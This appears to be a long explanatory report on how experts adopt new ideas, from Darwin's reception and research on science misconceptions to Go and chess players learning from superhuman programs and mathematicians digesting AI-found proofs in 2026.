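| Orthogenesis | A trend continues under its own momentum, even if it becomes harmful | The Irish elk, whose antlers supposedly grew too large for it |
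| Saltation | New species arise in sudden jumps | Darwin's ally Thomas Huxley, who favoured jumps over gradual change |

The German biologist August Weismann tried to refute Lamarckism by cutting the tails off baby mice for generations. Their descendants' tails did not get shorter. Lamarckians replied that an amputation was not a naturally acquired trait.

In most of these alternatives, something steers the variations, so evolution has a direction. In Darwin's theory the variations have no direction, and the fit between an organism and its surroundings comes entirely from which individuals survive. The American palaeontologist O. C. Marsh said in 1877 that "to doubt evolution today is to doubt science", yet he believed that an internal force made brains grow from one generation to the next. Kuhn thought that giving up the idea of a goal was the hardest part of accepting Darwin. Some biologists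 accepted the name "evolution" but still thought of change as progress towards a goal.

However, these biologists shared a belief in common descent as well as a name. Common descent was itself a large change, and they used it successfully to explain fossils and the geographical distribution of animals. They had accepted half of the new framework and had reasons, some of them good, for rejecting the other half.

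Doubts about natural selection outlived the people who had argued with Darwin. *Charles Darwin as a theoretical biologist in the mechanistic tradition* (Penny, 2009) quotes a remark from 1921 that "a new generation has grown up that knows not Darwin". Planck's principle predicts the opposite, that a new generation will accept the ideas its elders resisted. In the 1930s, R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright showed mathematically how selection could act on genes, and by the 1940s biologists had combined genetics with natural selection in what they called the modern synthesis. Natural selection took about eighty years to win general acceptance, compared with about twenty for common descent.

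### Newton's laws and the Force Concept Inventory

Many students who learn about evolution still think that it guarantees organisms the traits they need. Researchers have measured misconceptions most thoroughly in mechanics. Their best-known test is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and two colleagues published in 1992. Each multiple-choice question has one answer that follows from Newton's laws and several wrong ones that match common confusions (*Brain activity links performance in science reasoning with conceptual approach*).

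One question asks which forces act on a steel ball after a boy has thrown it straight up, if air resistance is negligible. The correct answer is gravity alone, pulling down with almost constant strength. A popular wrong answer adds an upward force that weakens until the ball reaches the top.

This wrong answer treats force as the cause of motion, whereas in Newton's mechanics force causes a change in motion. If the ball leaves the boy's hand at 10 metres per second, it is rising at 5.1 metres per second after half a second and at 0.2 after one second. After one and a half seconds it is falling at 4.7. Its velocity changes by 4.9 metres per second every half-second, on the way up and on the way down, so the same force must be acting throughout.

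The psychologist Susan Carey (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, describes John Clement's earlier version of the question, which used a tossed coin. Even students with a year of college physics drew an upward force on the rising coin. They explained that the coin was going up because the force of the throw was still greater than gravity. Medieval scholars had a similar theory, in which a thrower gives an object an "impetus" that keeps it moving until the impetus runs out.

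Ordinary teaching changes these answers less than teachers expect. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake compared scores before and after 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, on the inventory or a close predecessor. He measured the share of the possible improvement that each class achieved:

gain = (final score − initial score) ÷ (100 − initial score).

The average gain was 0.23 in traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in courses where students worked through problems and discussed them with immediate feedback. A class that started at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent after a traditional course and 69 per cent after an interactive one. Teachers volunteered these results, which may overstate the gains in interactive courses. Even so, the average interactive class missed about half of the possible improvement.

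### Intuitions that survive training

A student who gives the right answer may still have the old idea. In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked what happens to people's naive theories when they learn scientific ones. In a larger study, published in 2012 and reported in Scientific American, they asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. The statements were of four kinds and covered fifty concepts in ten subjects, from astronomy to fractions.

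| | True according to science | False according to science |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition agrees | Rocks are composed of matter | Numbers are composed of matter |
| Intuition disagrees | Air is composed of matter | Fire is composed of matter |

The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. This effect appeared for 86 per cent of the concepts, including some they had learned as children.

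*Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) used the same statements to test whether the effect fades with time. It compared 104 younger adults (average age 19.6) with 48 older adults (average age 65.1). The younger group took 0.36 seconds longer to answer correctly when the answer contradicted intuition, and the older group took 0.69 seconds longer. The lag had not faded, but these figures are weak evidence that it grows, because older people answered everything more slowly and fractions accounted for nearly a third of their average lag. With fractions excluded, the younger group's lag was about 9 per cent of the time it needed for intuitive statements, and the older group's was about 12 per cent.

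Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others but still had a lag of 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who were not professors. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of scientific training.

In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested physical scientists from leading American universities on another intuition, that natural things exist for a purpose. The scientists judged explanations such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize", some with about three seconds for each and others with no time limit. Those under time pressure accepted more of the false explanations, though they still did well on control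 statements. Scientists accepted fewer than undergraduates did, but about as many as humanities scholars. Long education therefore seems to reduce this kind of thinking, but a career in science seems to reduce it little further.

Alzheimer's patients make such mistakes even without time pressure. In studies that Shtulman and Harrington review, patients tended to say that the sun is alive and trees are not, as young children do. They were also more willing than healthy people of the same age to accept that rain exists so that plants can drink. Patients did not make similar errors on physical reasoning tasks of comparable difficulty. It is hard to see why illness would bring back childhood ideas that learning had erased. However, patients might have formed these ideas afresh, since the sun still appears to move by itself.

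*Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) points out a shared weakness in the studies of professional scientists. Many of the scientists were answering questions outside their specialities, and a string theorist, for example, may think about moss no more often than anyone else does.

Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) partly avoided this problem in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*. They scanned the brains of 25 people with physics doctorates, who judged 64 short statements about physics and 64 about biology during the scan. The statements came in pairs on the same concept, one consistent with a common naive idea and one contradicting it.

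| | Correct, intuition agrees | Correct, intuition disagrees | Extra time when intuition disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% | 80.6% | 0.64 seconds |
| Biology | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.27 seconds |

The lag was longer in the physicists' own field, which is surprising if expertise gradually weakens naive ideas. But the physics and biology statements differed in length, so the gap between the lags may mean little.

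Several areas at the front of the physicists' brains were more active when science and intuition disagreed. These areas help people suppress a tempting response, and Allaire-Duquette and colleagues think the physicists were suppressing naive ideas. But the same areas become active in other demanding tasks, such as holding information in mind. If suppression produced this activity 90 per cent of the time and ordinary hard thinking 60 per cent of the time, seeing the activity would raise the odds of suppression by only half. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise considerable caution.

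Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Neural and Cognitive Underpinnings of Counterintuitive Science and Maths Reasoning in Adolescence*, describe the evidence for suppression as inconsistent across studies. In their own scanning study, they gave 34 adolescents counterintuitive problems and separate tests of suppression, and concluded that visual and spatial attention may also help people reason against intuition.

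### Theories of conceptual change

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982) developed the standard theory of conceptual change in science education by applying ideas from the philosophers of science Kuhn and Lakatos to students. Their paper, *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, proposed that learners replace a central concept only if they are dissatisfied with it and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful, meaning that it opens up new questions.

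They illustrated this with interviews about special relativity. One student read an explanation of how to synchronize two distant clocks and repeated it without hesitation, but never compared it with her own attempt at the problem. A physics instructor recalled the same passage less fluently because he had been sorting out his own ideas by testing the new concept against the old one.

The four conditions help explain why the impetus idea lasts. A student who pushes a table sees it stop when he stops pushing, because friction brings it to rest, so everyday experience gives him no reason to be dissatisfied with the idea. Language reinforces other intuitions, as when people talk of sunrises and warm coats.

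The psychologist Michelene Chi thinks the hardest misconceptions come from putting a thing in the wrong basic category. Many students treat heat as a substance that flows into objects and can be trapped by a coat, whereas physicists treat it as a process, the transfer of energy between particles. More facts about heat don't help much, because students interpret them as facts about a substance. On Chi's account, they first need to learn the right category. Shtulman and Young, in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, cite a 2006 study by James Slotta and Chi in which students who first learned about the relevant kind of process then understood electric current better. Chi's theory resembles Kuhn's later account of revolutions as changes of classification.

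The education researcher Andrea diSessa thinks beginners have many small pieces of knowledge, each drawn from experience, and that the situation determines which one they use. He doubts that they have a theory to replace. For example, people often think that summer is hot because the Earth is closest to the Sun then. They are using the rule that moving closer to a source of heat makes one warmer, which works for a stove. An expert keeps this rule and learns where it doesn't apply.

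Shtulman defends a fourth view, in which people keep the intuitive theory alongside the scientific one and have to suppress it whenever the two disagree.

The lags and the Alzheimer's results are evidence against the idea that new concepts simply replace old ones. If learning Newton's laws erased the idea of impetus, that idea should no longer slow anyone down. This does not refute the four conditions, because they describe when a person adopts a new concept, and someone might adopt it for exactly those reasons while keeping the old one.

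Shtulman and Young's 2024 study supports coexistence more directly. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute lesson that explained either life or matter and refuted common mistakes about it. Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied rose from 81 to 92 per cent. They also answered faster the second time, but the extra time they took on counterintuitive statements shrank no more for the topic they had studied than for the other one. The lesson seems to have helped students choose the scientific answer more often without removing its conflict with the intuitive one.

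These results fit both Shtulman's view that misconceptions are organized theories and diSessa's view that they are separate pieces of knowledge. Shtulman and Harrington argue that the lag suggests an organized theory because it appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject, and that nobody would call a scientist's beliefs fragmented. But separate pieces could also slow people down on four of five concepts. On diSessa's account, experts also keep the old pieces, so one might expect a lag in scientists too.

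A better test is whether the same person uses the same idea from one problem to the next. In 2004 diSessa and two colleagues repeated a Greek study in which most children had seemed to use a consistent concept of force, and found much less consistency among American children. That favours diSessa's view, at least for force. Chi's categories are compatible with either view, since a learner could acquire a new category for heat and keep the old one.

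### Does a slow answer mean a false belief?

A person who correctly says that the Earth goes round the Sun does not believe the opposite just because he takes half a second longer than he does to say that the Moon goes round the Earth. The delay shows at most that something else came to mind. A bilingual speaker may also hesitate while choosing between two languages, without being mistaken about either. Many of the words used in such tests have an everyday sense as well as a scientific one. For example, "weight" in the everyday sense means heaviness in the hand, and a cloud has none.

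Another possibility is that people respond slowly to statements like "air has weight" because they rarely see "air" and "weight" in the same sentence. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, compared this explanation with competition between theories. Both helped to predict people's responses, but competing theories accounted for three to five times as much of the variation.

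Some of the statements are also ambiguous for experts. Shtulman and Harrington counted "ice has heat" as true, although physics textbooks usually reserve "heat" for energy that is moving from one body to another. They counted "heat increases an object's weight" as false, but according to E = mc², heating a kilogram of iron by 100°C increases its mass by about half a billionth of a gram. A flame consists largely of hot gas, so a chemist might hesitate over whether fire is composed of matter. A physicist could answer slowly, or give the "wrong" answer, because he knows more physics than the statement assumes.

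This cannot explain the students' lag over the Earth and the Sun, but it weakens the evidence about scientists. Allaire-Duquette's group used their own statements, written at a reading level suited to twelve-year-olds, and people with physics doctorates still got about a fifth of the counterintuitive ones in their own field wrong. Some of these errors may be real misconceptions, but ambiguous wording seems at least as likely to have caused many of them.

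The tests also provide little evidence about scientific judgement, because a researcher who designs an experiment has weeks to correct a first impression and colleagues who can object to it. The scientists in Kelemen's study did better without a time limit. Students taking the Force Concept Inventory have time to think and still choose the upward force, so their answers are much stronger evidence of a misconception than any delay in answering.

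Nobody seems to have published a replication with a larger group of professional scientists in 2025 or 2026. A 2026 conference paper by Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, listed by Boston University, reports that explaining the mechanisms of misconceptions helps people learn counterintuitive material. *From Knowledge to Intuition* (Schoenmakers and De Neys, May 2026) presents an experiment that could test the suppression theory more directly. Participants give a quick first answer to a counterintuitive statement and then a considered one. If experts' quick answers are usually wrong and they then correct them, they are probably suppressing an old idea, but if their quick answers are already right, the scientific idea has become intuitive.

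## What have Go and chess players learned from programs that beat them?

The scientists in the earlier cases learned their new frameworks from other people. Chess and Go players have also had to learn from machines, and they have done so for longer than any other experts. Companies were selling chess computers by 1977, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Games also leave better evidence of learning than science does. Databases hold the moves of tens of thousands of professional games, and a strong program can estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Professional Go players aren't allowed to consult a program during a match, so if their moves improve, the players must have learned something.

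Players used the early chess computers more for practice than for instruction. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka compared players in Western Europe, who had access to the computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who had access only from 1989. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) report in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that only players weaker than the computers benefited. The best evidence of experts learning from a superhuman program comes from Go.

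### AlphaGo and the corners of the board

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Lee and other experts expected him to win all five, but he lost 4–1.

The 37th move of the second game became famous. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's, to press Lee's stone down towards the edge. Go players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line, because pressing from higher up lets the opponent enclose a wide strip of territory. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalled that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

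It is hard to learn much from one such move, because the same position will almost never arise again. Corner play is easier to learn from, because every game has four corners and players have refined standard sequences for them over centuries. A common opening move is to place a stone where the fourth lines from two edges cross. The opponent can then invade where the third lines cross and take a small territory in the corner, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Teachers used to advise against invading early, because such a wall is most useful while the board is nearly empty. But the new programs did invade early, often leaving out a few moves that would have strengthened the defender's wall, and professionals began to do the same.

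In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how much corner play changed in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They treated the first eight alternating moves in a corner as a pattern. Leela, the first public program stronger than any human, appeared in February 2017. The pattern that became most popular afterwards had almost never appeared before, but its share soon reached 18.7 per cent, and the old favourites quickly became obsolete. Only quantum mechanics spread at a comparable speed among the scientific frameworks in the earlier cases.

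Play also became more uniform. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years, but their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent. The chance that two games picked at random would start with the same corner pattern rose from about 1 in 200 before 2017 to about 1 in 20 afterwards. Players also spent less time on the opening moves and more on the later stages, which suggests that they had prepared the openings in advance.

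### How much did professional play improve?

A popular new move is not necessarily a better one. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program called KataGo to find its own preferred move in the same position. They then calculated

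quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

with the win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gives 52, the human's move scores 97. Average quality had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, and it then rose sharply.

They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move tends to come later as the record of past games grows, because there are more games to match. After 2016 it suddenly began to come earlier. The table compares the quality of these first new moves with that of all other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game.

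| | Before superhuman programs | After superhuman programs |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.11 percentage points, nearly twice as much as other moves. They used to be 0.61 points worse than other moves on average and are now about 0.1 points worse, so the figures do not show that novelty itself made players better.

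The timing of the improvement suggests that players needed to see a program's analysis as well as its moves to learn much from it. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. After AlphaGo's victory, players could study its moves but could only guess at the plans behind them, and their play hardly improved. It improved markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. Leela Zero showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and how the game would probably continue.

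The researchers used South Korea's compulsory military service to test whether players improved because of the programs or simply because they had another year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's games. Military service cut some male players off from the programs for 18 to 24 months. After Leela Zero's release, players with access improved and those without it did not. This suggests that access mattered, although soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

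### Differences by age and skill

To study training with the programs, Choi and colleagues analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, a professional's average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30 per cent. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the improvement adds roughly 11 percentage points to the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved.

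This estimate compares each player with their earlier self, so it measures conversion rather than the replacement of older professionals by newcomers who grew up with the programs.

Players under 27, the median age, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. If the two groups played equally often, the younger players gained a little under 0.9 points and the older ones a little over 0.6. In games between the two groups, the younger players' win rate rose from 53.1 to 58.5 per cent, but adjusting for differences such as ranking reduces the rise to 2.4 percentage points. Age thus affected how much professionals learned, but the older players still made about 70 per cent or more of the younger ones' gains, much more than Planck's principle would lead us to expect.

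Nobody recorded how much each player used the programs, so the younger players may have learned more from each hour of study or spent more hours studying with a program. There was also no group without access to compare them with. Players from China and South Korea improved more than those from Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower, so exposure probably explains part of the difference.

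More practice alone does not seem to explain the gains. Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015, was far weaker than the best professionals, and their play did not improve after it came out.

Weaker professionals closed up to 49 per cent of the gap, slightly more than the top tenth, who closed up to 45 per cent. Yet in Choi and colleagues' study of corner patterns, the top tenth had changed their openings more. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 67 per cent of the top tenth's corner play and 53 per cent of the bottom tenth's. The researchers think stronger players can better work out why an unexplained move is good. They also point out that the best players have no stronger human to learn from, which gives them more reason to rely on a program.

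### Did players understand the moves or memorise them?

A player who memorises a program's openings can play them without knowing why they are good. Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorisation could explain the whole improvement. In one test, they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.

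By the 21st move, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a player can hardly have memorised the best reply. Yet the quality of play rose for moves 21 to 50. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that a move copied from such a game would no longer count as new, and still found that human play became more novel after 2016.

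The first test does not fully rule out memorisation, because the programs display several good moves and a player might memorise the second choice. Many players also trained with programs other than KataGo. But memorisation cannot easily explain better play in positions that nobody has seen, so players seem to have learned something general about which positions are good.

In the Korean study, players improved over their first 50 moves or so but not over later ones. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains in the opening. Middle-game positions vary more from game to game, so players have less chance to study similar ones beforehand. They can apply what they have learned to some new positions, but apparently not in every part of the game.

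These studies give little evidence of understanding in the full sense, because none of them asked players to explain their moves. Go professionals used to replay a finished game together and discuss which moves were mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said the programs had made this "almost meaningless", because they show how each move changes the chance of winning. A drop in that chance shows which move was a mistake, but not why it was one.

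### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Chess researchers have tried to extract ideas from a program directly. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it still came to represent many human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

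AlphaZero's neural network processes a chess position in layers, and each layer represents the position as a list of numbers. In one of the layers that the researchers studied, the list has 16,384 numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, which is a list of weights, one for each number. The strength of the concept in a position is then

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

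To find the weights, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with worse sequences it had considered from the same position. They looked for the weights with the smallest total size that gave the chosen sequence the higher score at every step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 4, 1 and 2 after the chosen move and 1, 1 and 3 after a rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 would give the chosen move a score of 4 and the rejected one a score of 1. Keeping the total size small makes most of the weights zero, which removes irrelevant information.

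The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Because both versions are strong, the ideas behind these differences are likely to be difficult.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

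The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, then tested which set of activity could better reconstruct the concept's direction. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Because this test measures only what people play, a concept could pass as novel even though grandmasters know it, since they might avoid it because they think it is bad.

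Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

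| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published paper gives the last player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages fit 16.)

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a poor exchange, and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four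 puzzles on this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten that changed would rise about 5 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but chance could still explain it.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved only because they learned to look for strange moves, or because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues think such experienced players already look for unusual ideas, but accept that learning to look for them could explain part of the improvement.

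Their own test on the earlier version of AlphaZero suggests another explanation. Training it on positions that illustrated a concept improved its choice of moves even in random positions, and by more than training it on random positions did. The positions chosen to illustrate concepts may therefore be good teaching material in general. Teaching a second group of grandmasters with other difficult positions from AlphaZero's games would show whether the concepts themselves mattered.

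The researchers also had no precise words for what they were teaching. They described one concept as using tactical weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive aims, which could describe much of good chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. These players could think of the move but did not trust it enough to play it. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or used them in tournaments.

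### Can people pass on a machine's discovery?

For an idea to last, the people who learn it from a machine must be able to teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people and a simple puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost a sum. They could take a series of 200-point rewards, for a total of up to 2,000. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 at the start, which opened the way to seven rewards of 400:

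7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

People dislike early losses, so this strategy is hard to find. A learning program found it after a few minutes of training.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. All the players were human in 15 groups, while in the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were programs. Each player in the later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program. They watched and copied that player's solutions, then solved new networks on their own for the next generation to study. Nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

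In the all-human groups, one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed groups, 90 per cent of the first learners chose to study a machine. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of these 15 groups, even though only the second generation had learned directly from machines. In each generation of learners in the mixed groups, about 30 to 50 per cent wrote that one should accept losses, so many had learned a rule they could state.

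But the other six groups lost the strategy. The mixed groups' average lead over the all-human groups also shrank from about 405 points among the first learners to 229 in the last generation. Each generation learned from only a few examples, and the written descriptions were not passed on. People who could talk to one another might have preserved the strategy better.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to pass on and visibly better than what they already do. They had to adjust their puzzle to meet these conditions, because in pilot versions people either found the strategy without help or could not learn it at all. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's idea can survive among people, but not how often real discoveries will have the right difficulty. The strategy, "accept losses first", is also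 much easier to pass on than a chess concept that its discoverers cannot describe.

### What games share with science, and what they lack

Go professionals were in some ways like scientists facing a new framework. They had spent years learning rules of good play from respected teachers, and the programs broke some of those rules. Many began using the programs' moves before anyone could fully explain them, as physicists did with quantum mechanics.

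The change in Go was closer to a large correction within a framework than to the adoption of a new one. Newton's critics disagreed with him about what counted as an explanation, but Go players all agreed on what counted as winning, and the programs did not change that. The basic concepts of the game also stayed the same. Players had to revise their judgement of what an early wall is worth, but "wall" and "territory" kept their meanings, whereas astronomers who followed Copernicus had to change the meaning of "planet".

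Go players could also test the new ideas quickly. A professional who doubted an early invasion could try it against a program that evening and see the estimated result of every alternative. Supporters of continental drift waited decades for surveys of the ocean floor. Incentives also differed. A Go player who rejected a better opening could expect to lose games, whereas an American geologist in the 1930s risked more by accepting drift than by rejecting it.

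A Go player can win with a move they cannot explain, but scientists usually want to know why a result holds. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level. In their view, AlphaFold remains a tool because its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins.

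## How well have mathematicians and physicists understood discoveries made by AI?

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians could usually verify an answer within days, but understanding why it was correct often took longer. They use the term "digestion" for turning a correct but opaque result into an explanation that experts can follow, teach and reuse.

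Three of the results concern the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The points where this function equals zero all have a real part between 0 and 1, apart from some that are easy to find. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that this real part is always exactly ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) states that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to x can be from its expected value. A zero with real part β adds an error of very roughly x^β. If x is 10²⁰, the error is about 10¹⁰ for β = 0.5 and 10¹⁸ for β = 0.9.

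The table lists the main results, starting with the one people understand best.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Understanding by early December |
|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds of the zeros have real part ½ | August | Mathematicians have new proofs and a stronger version |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | 20 July | A geometric explanation, with one step unexplained |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October | Specialists know which existing ideas the proof combines |
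| Equations of fluid flow can break down | September to November | A readable proof for one equation, a rough one for the other |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | A clear outline, but the hardest part exists only as computer code |

### The four-colour theorem and what Lean checks

Mathematicians had once before accepted a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer confirmed that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this brought experiment into mathematics, since readers had to trust the computer. Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, but they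 still needed a computer to check them. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy, however, and only the casework was too long for people to check.

Most of the 2026 results come with a proof in Lean, the language in which two groups are trying to write Mochizuki's theory. The code contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's axioms and earlier steps. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so an expert has to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers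 accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean itself.

A Lean proof is less reassuring when nobody has made these checks. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results in 722 papers and claimed Lean verification for about 42 per cent of the papers. Three days later, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, had said some of the formal versions appeared to prove less than the papers did. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a misplaced minus sign. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a mismatch between the written proof and the published Lean proof in OpenAI's work on fluid flow.

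### Two results that people digested quickly

In August Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and a colleague, Furman, used the company's AI model Claude to study the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians had already proved that slightly more than 5/12 of the zeros have real part ½, and Alpöge and Furman raised the proportion to slightly more than 2/3. Lamzouri published a new proof in September, and in October Knausgård raised the figure to 67.35 per cent, as *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) records.

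Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then derived the two-thirds bound from papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu that were about 25 years old. Ye asked whether mathematicians could have combined those papers at the time, 26 years before Claude. Perhaps they could have, but a proof is easier to find once people know that one exists. Experts can now prove the result with methods they already knew, and they have improved it, so they understand it by any ordinary standard.

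The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which might turn three numbers into three others. If the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches small volumes, is a constant other than zero, one can undo the map near every point. The conjecture was that one can then undo it everywhere, so two inputs never give the same output. On 20 July Alpöge announced a counterexample. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to

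(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. At the second point, xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two outputs are zero.

The formula does not show why such a map exists. A map of this degree has 360 coefficients, which must be chosen so that all 1,329 possible nonconstant terms in its determinant vanish. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. One day after the announcement, he published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new.

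Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear polynomial, so the product alone doesn't determine the pair. But if the original linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, a slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. The multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

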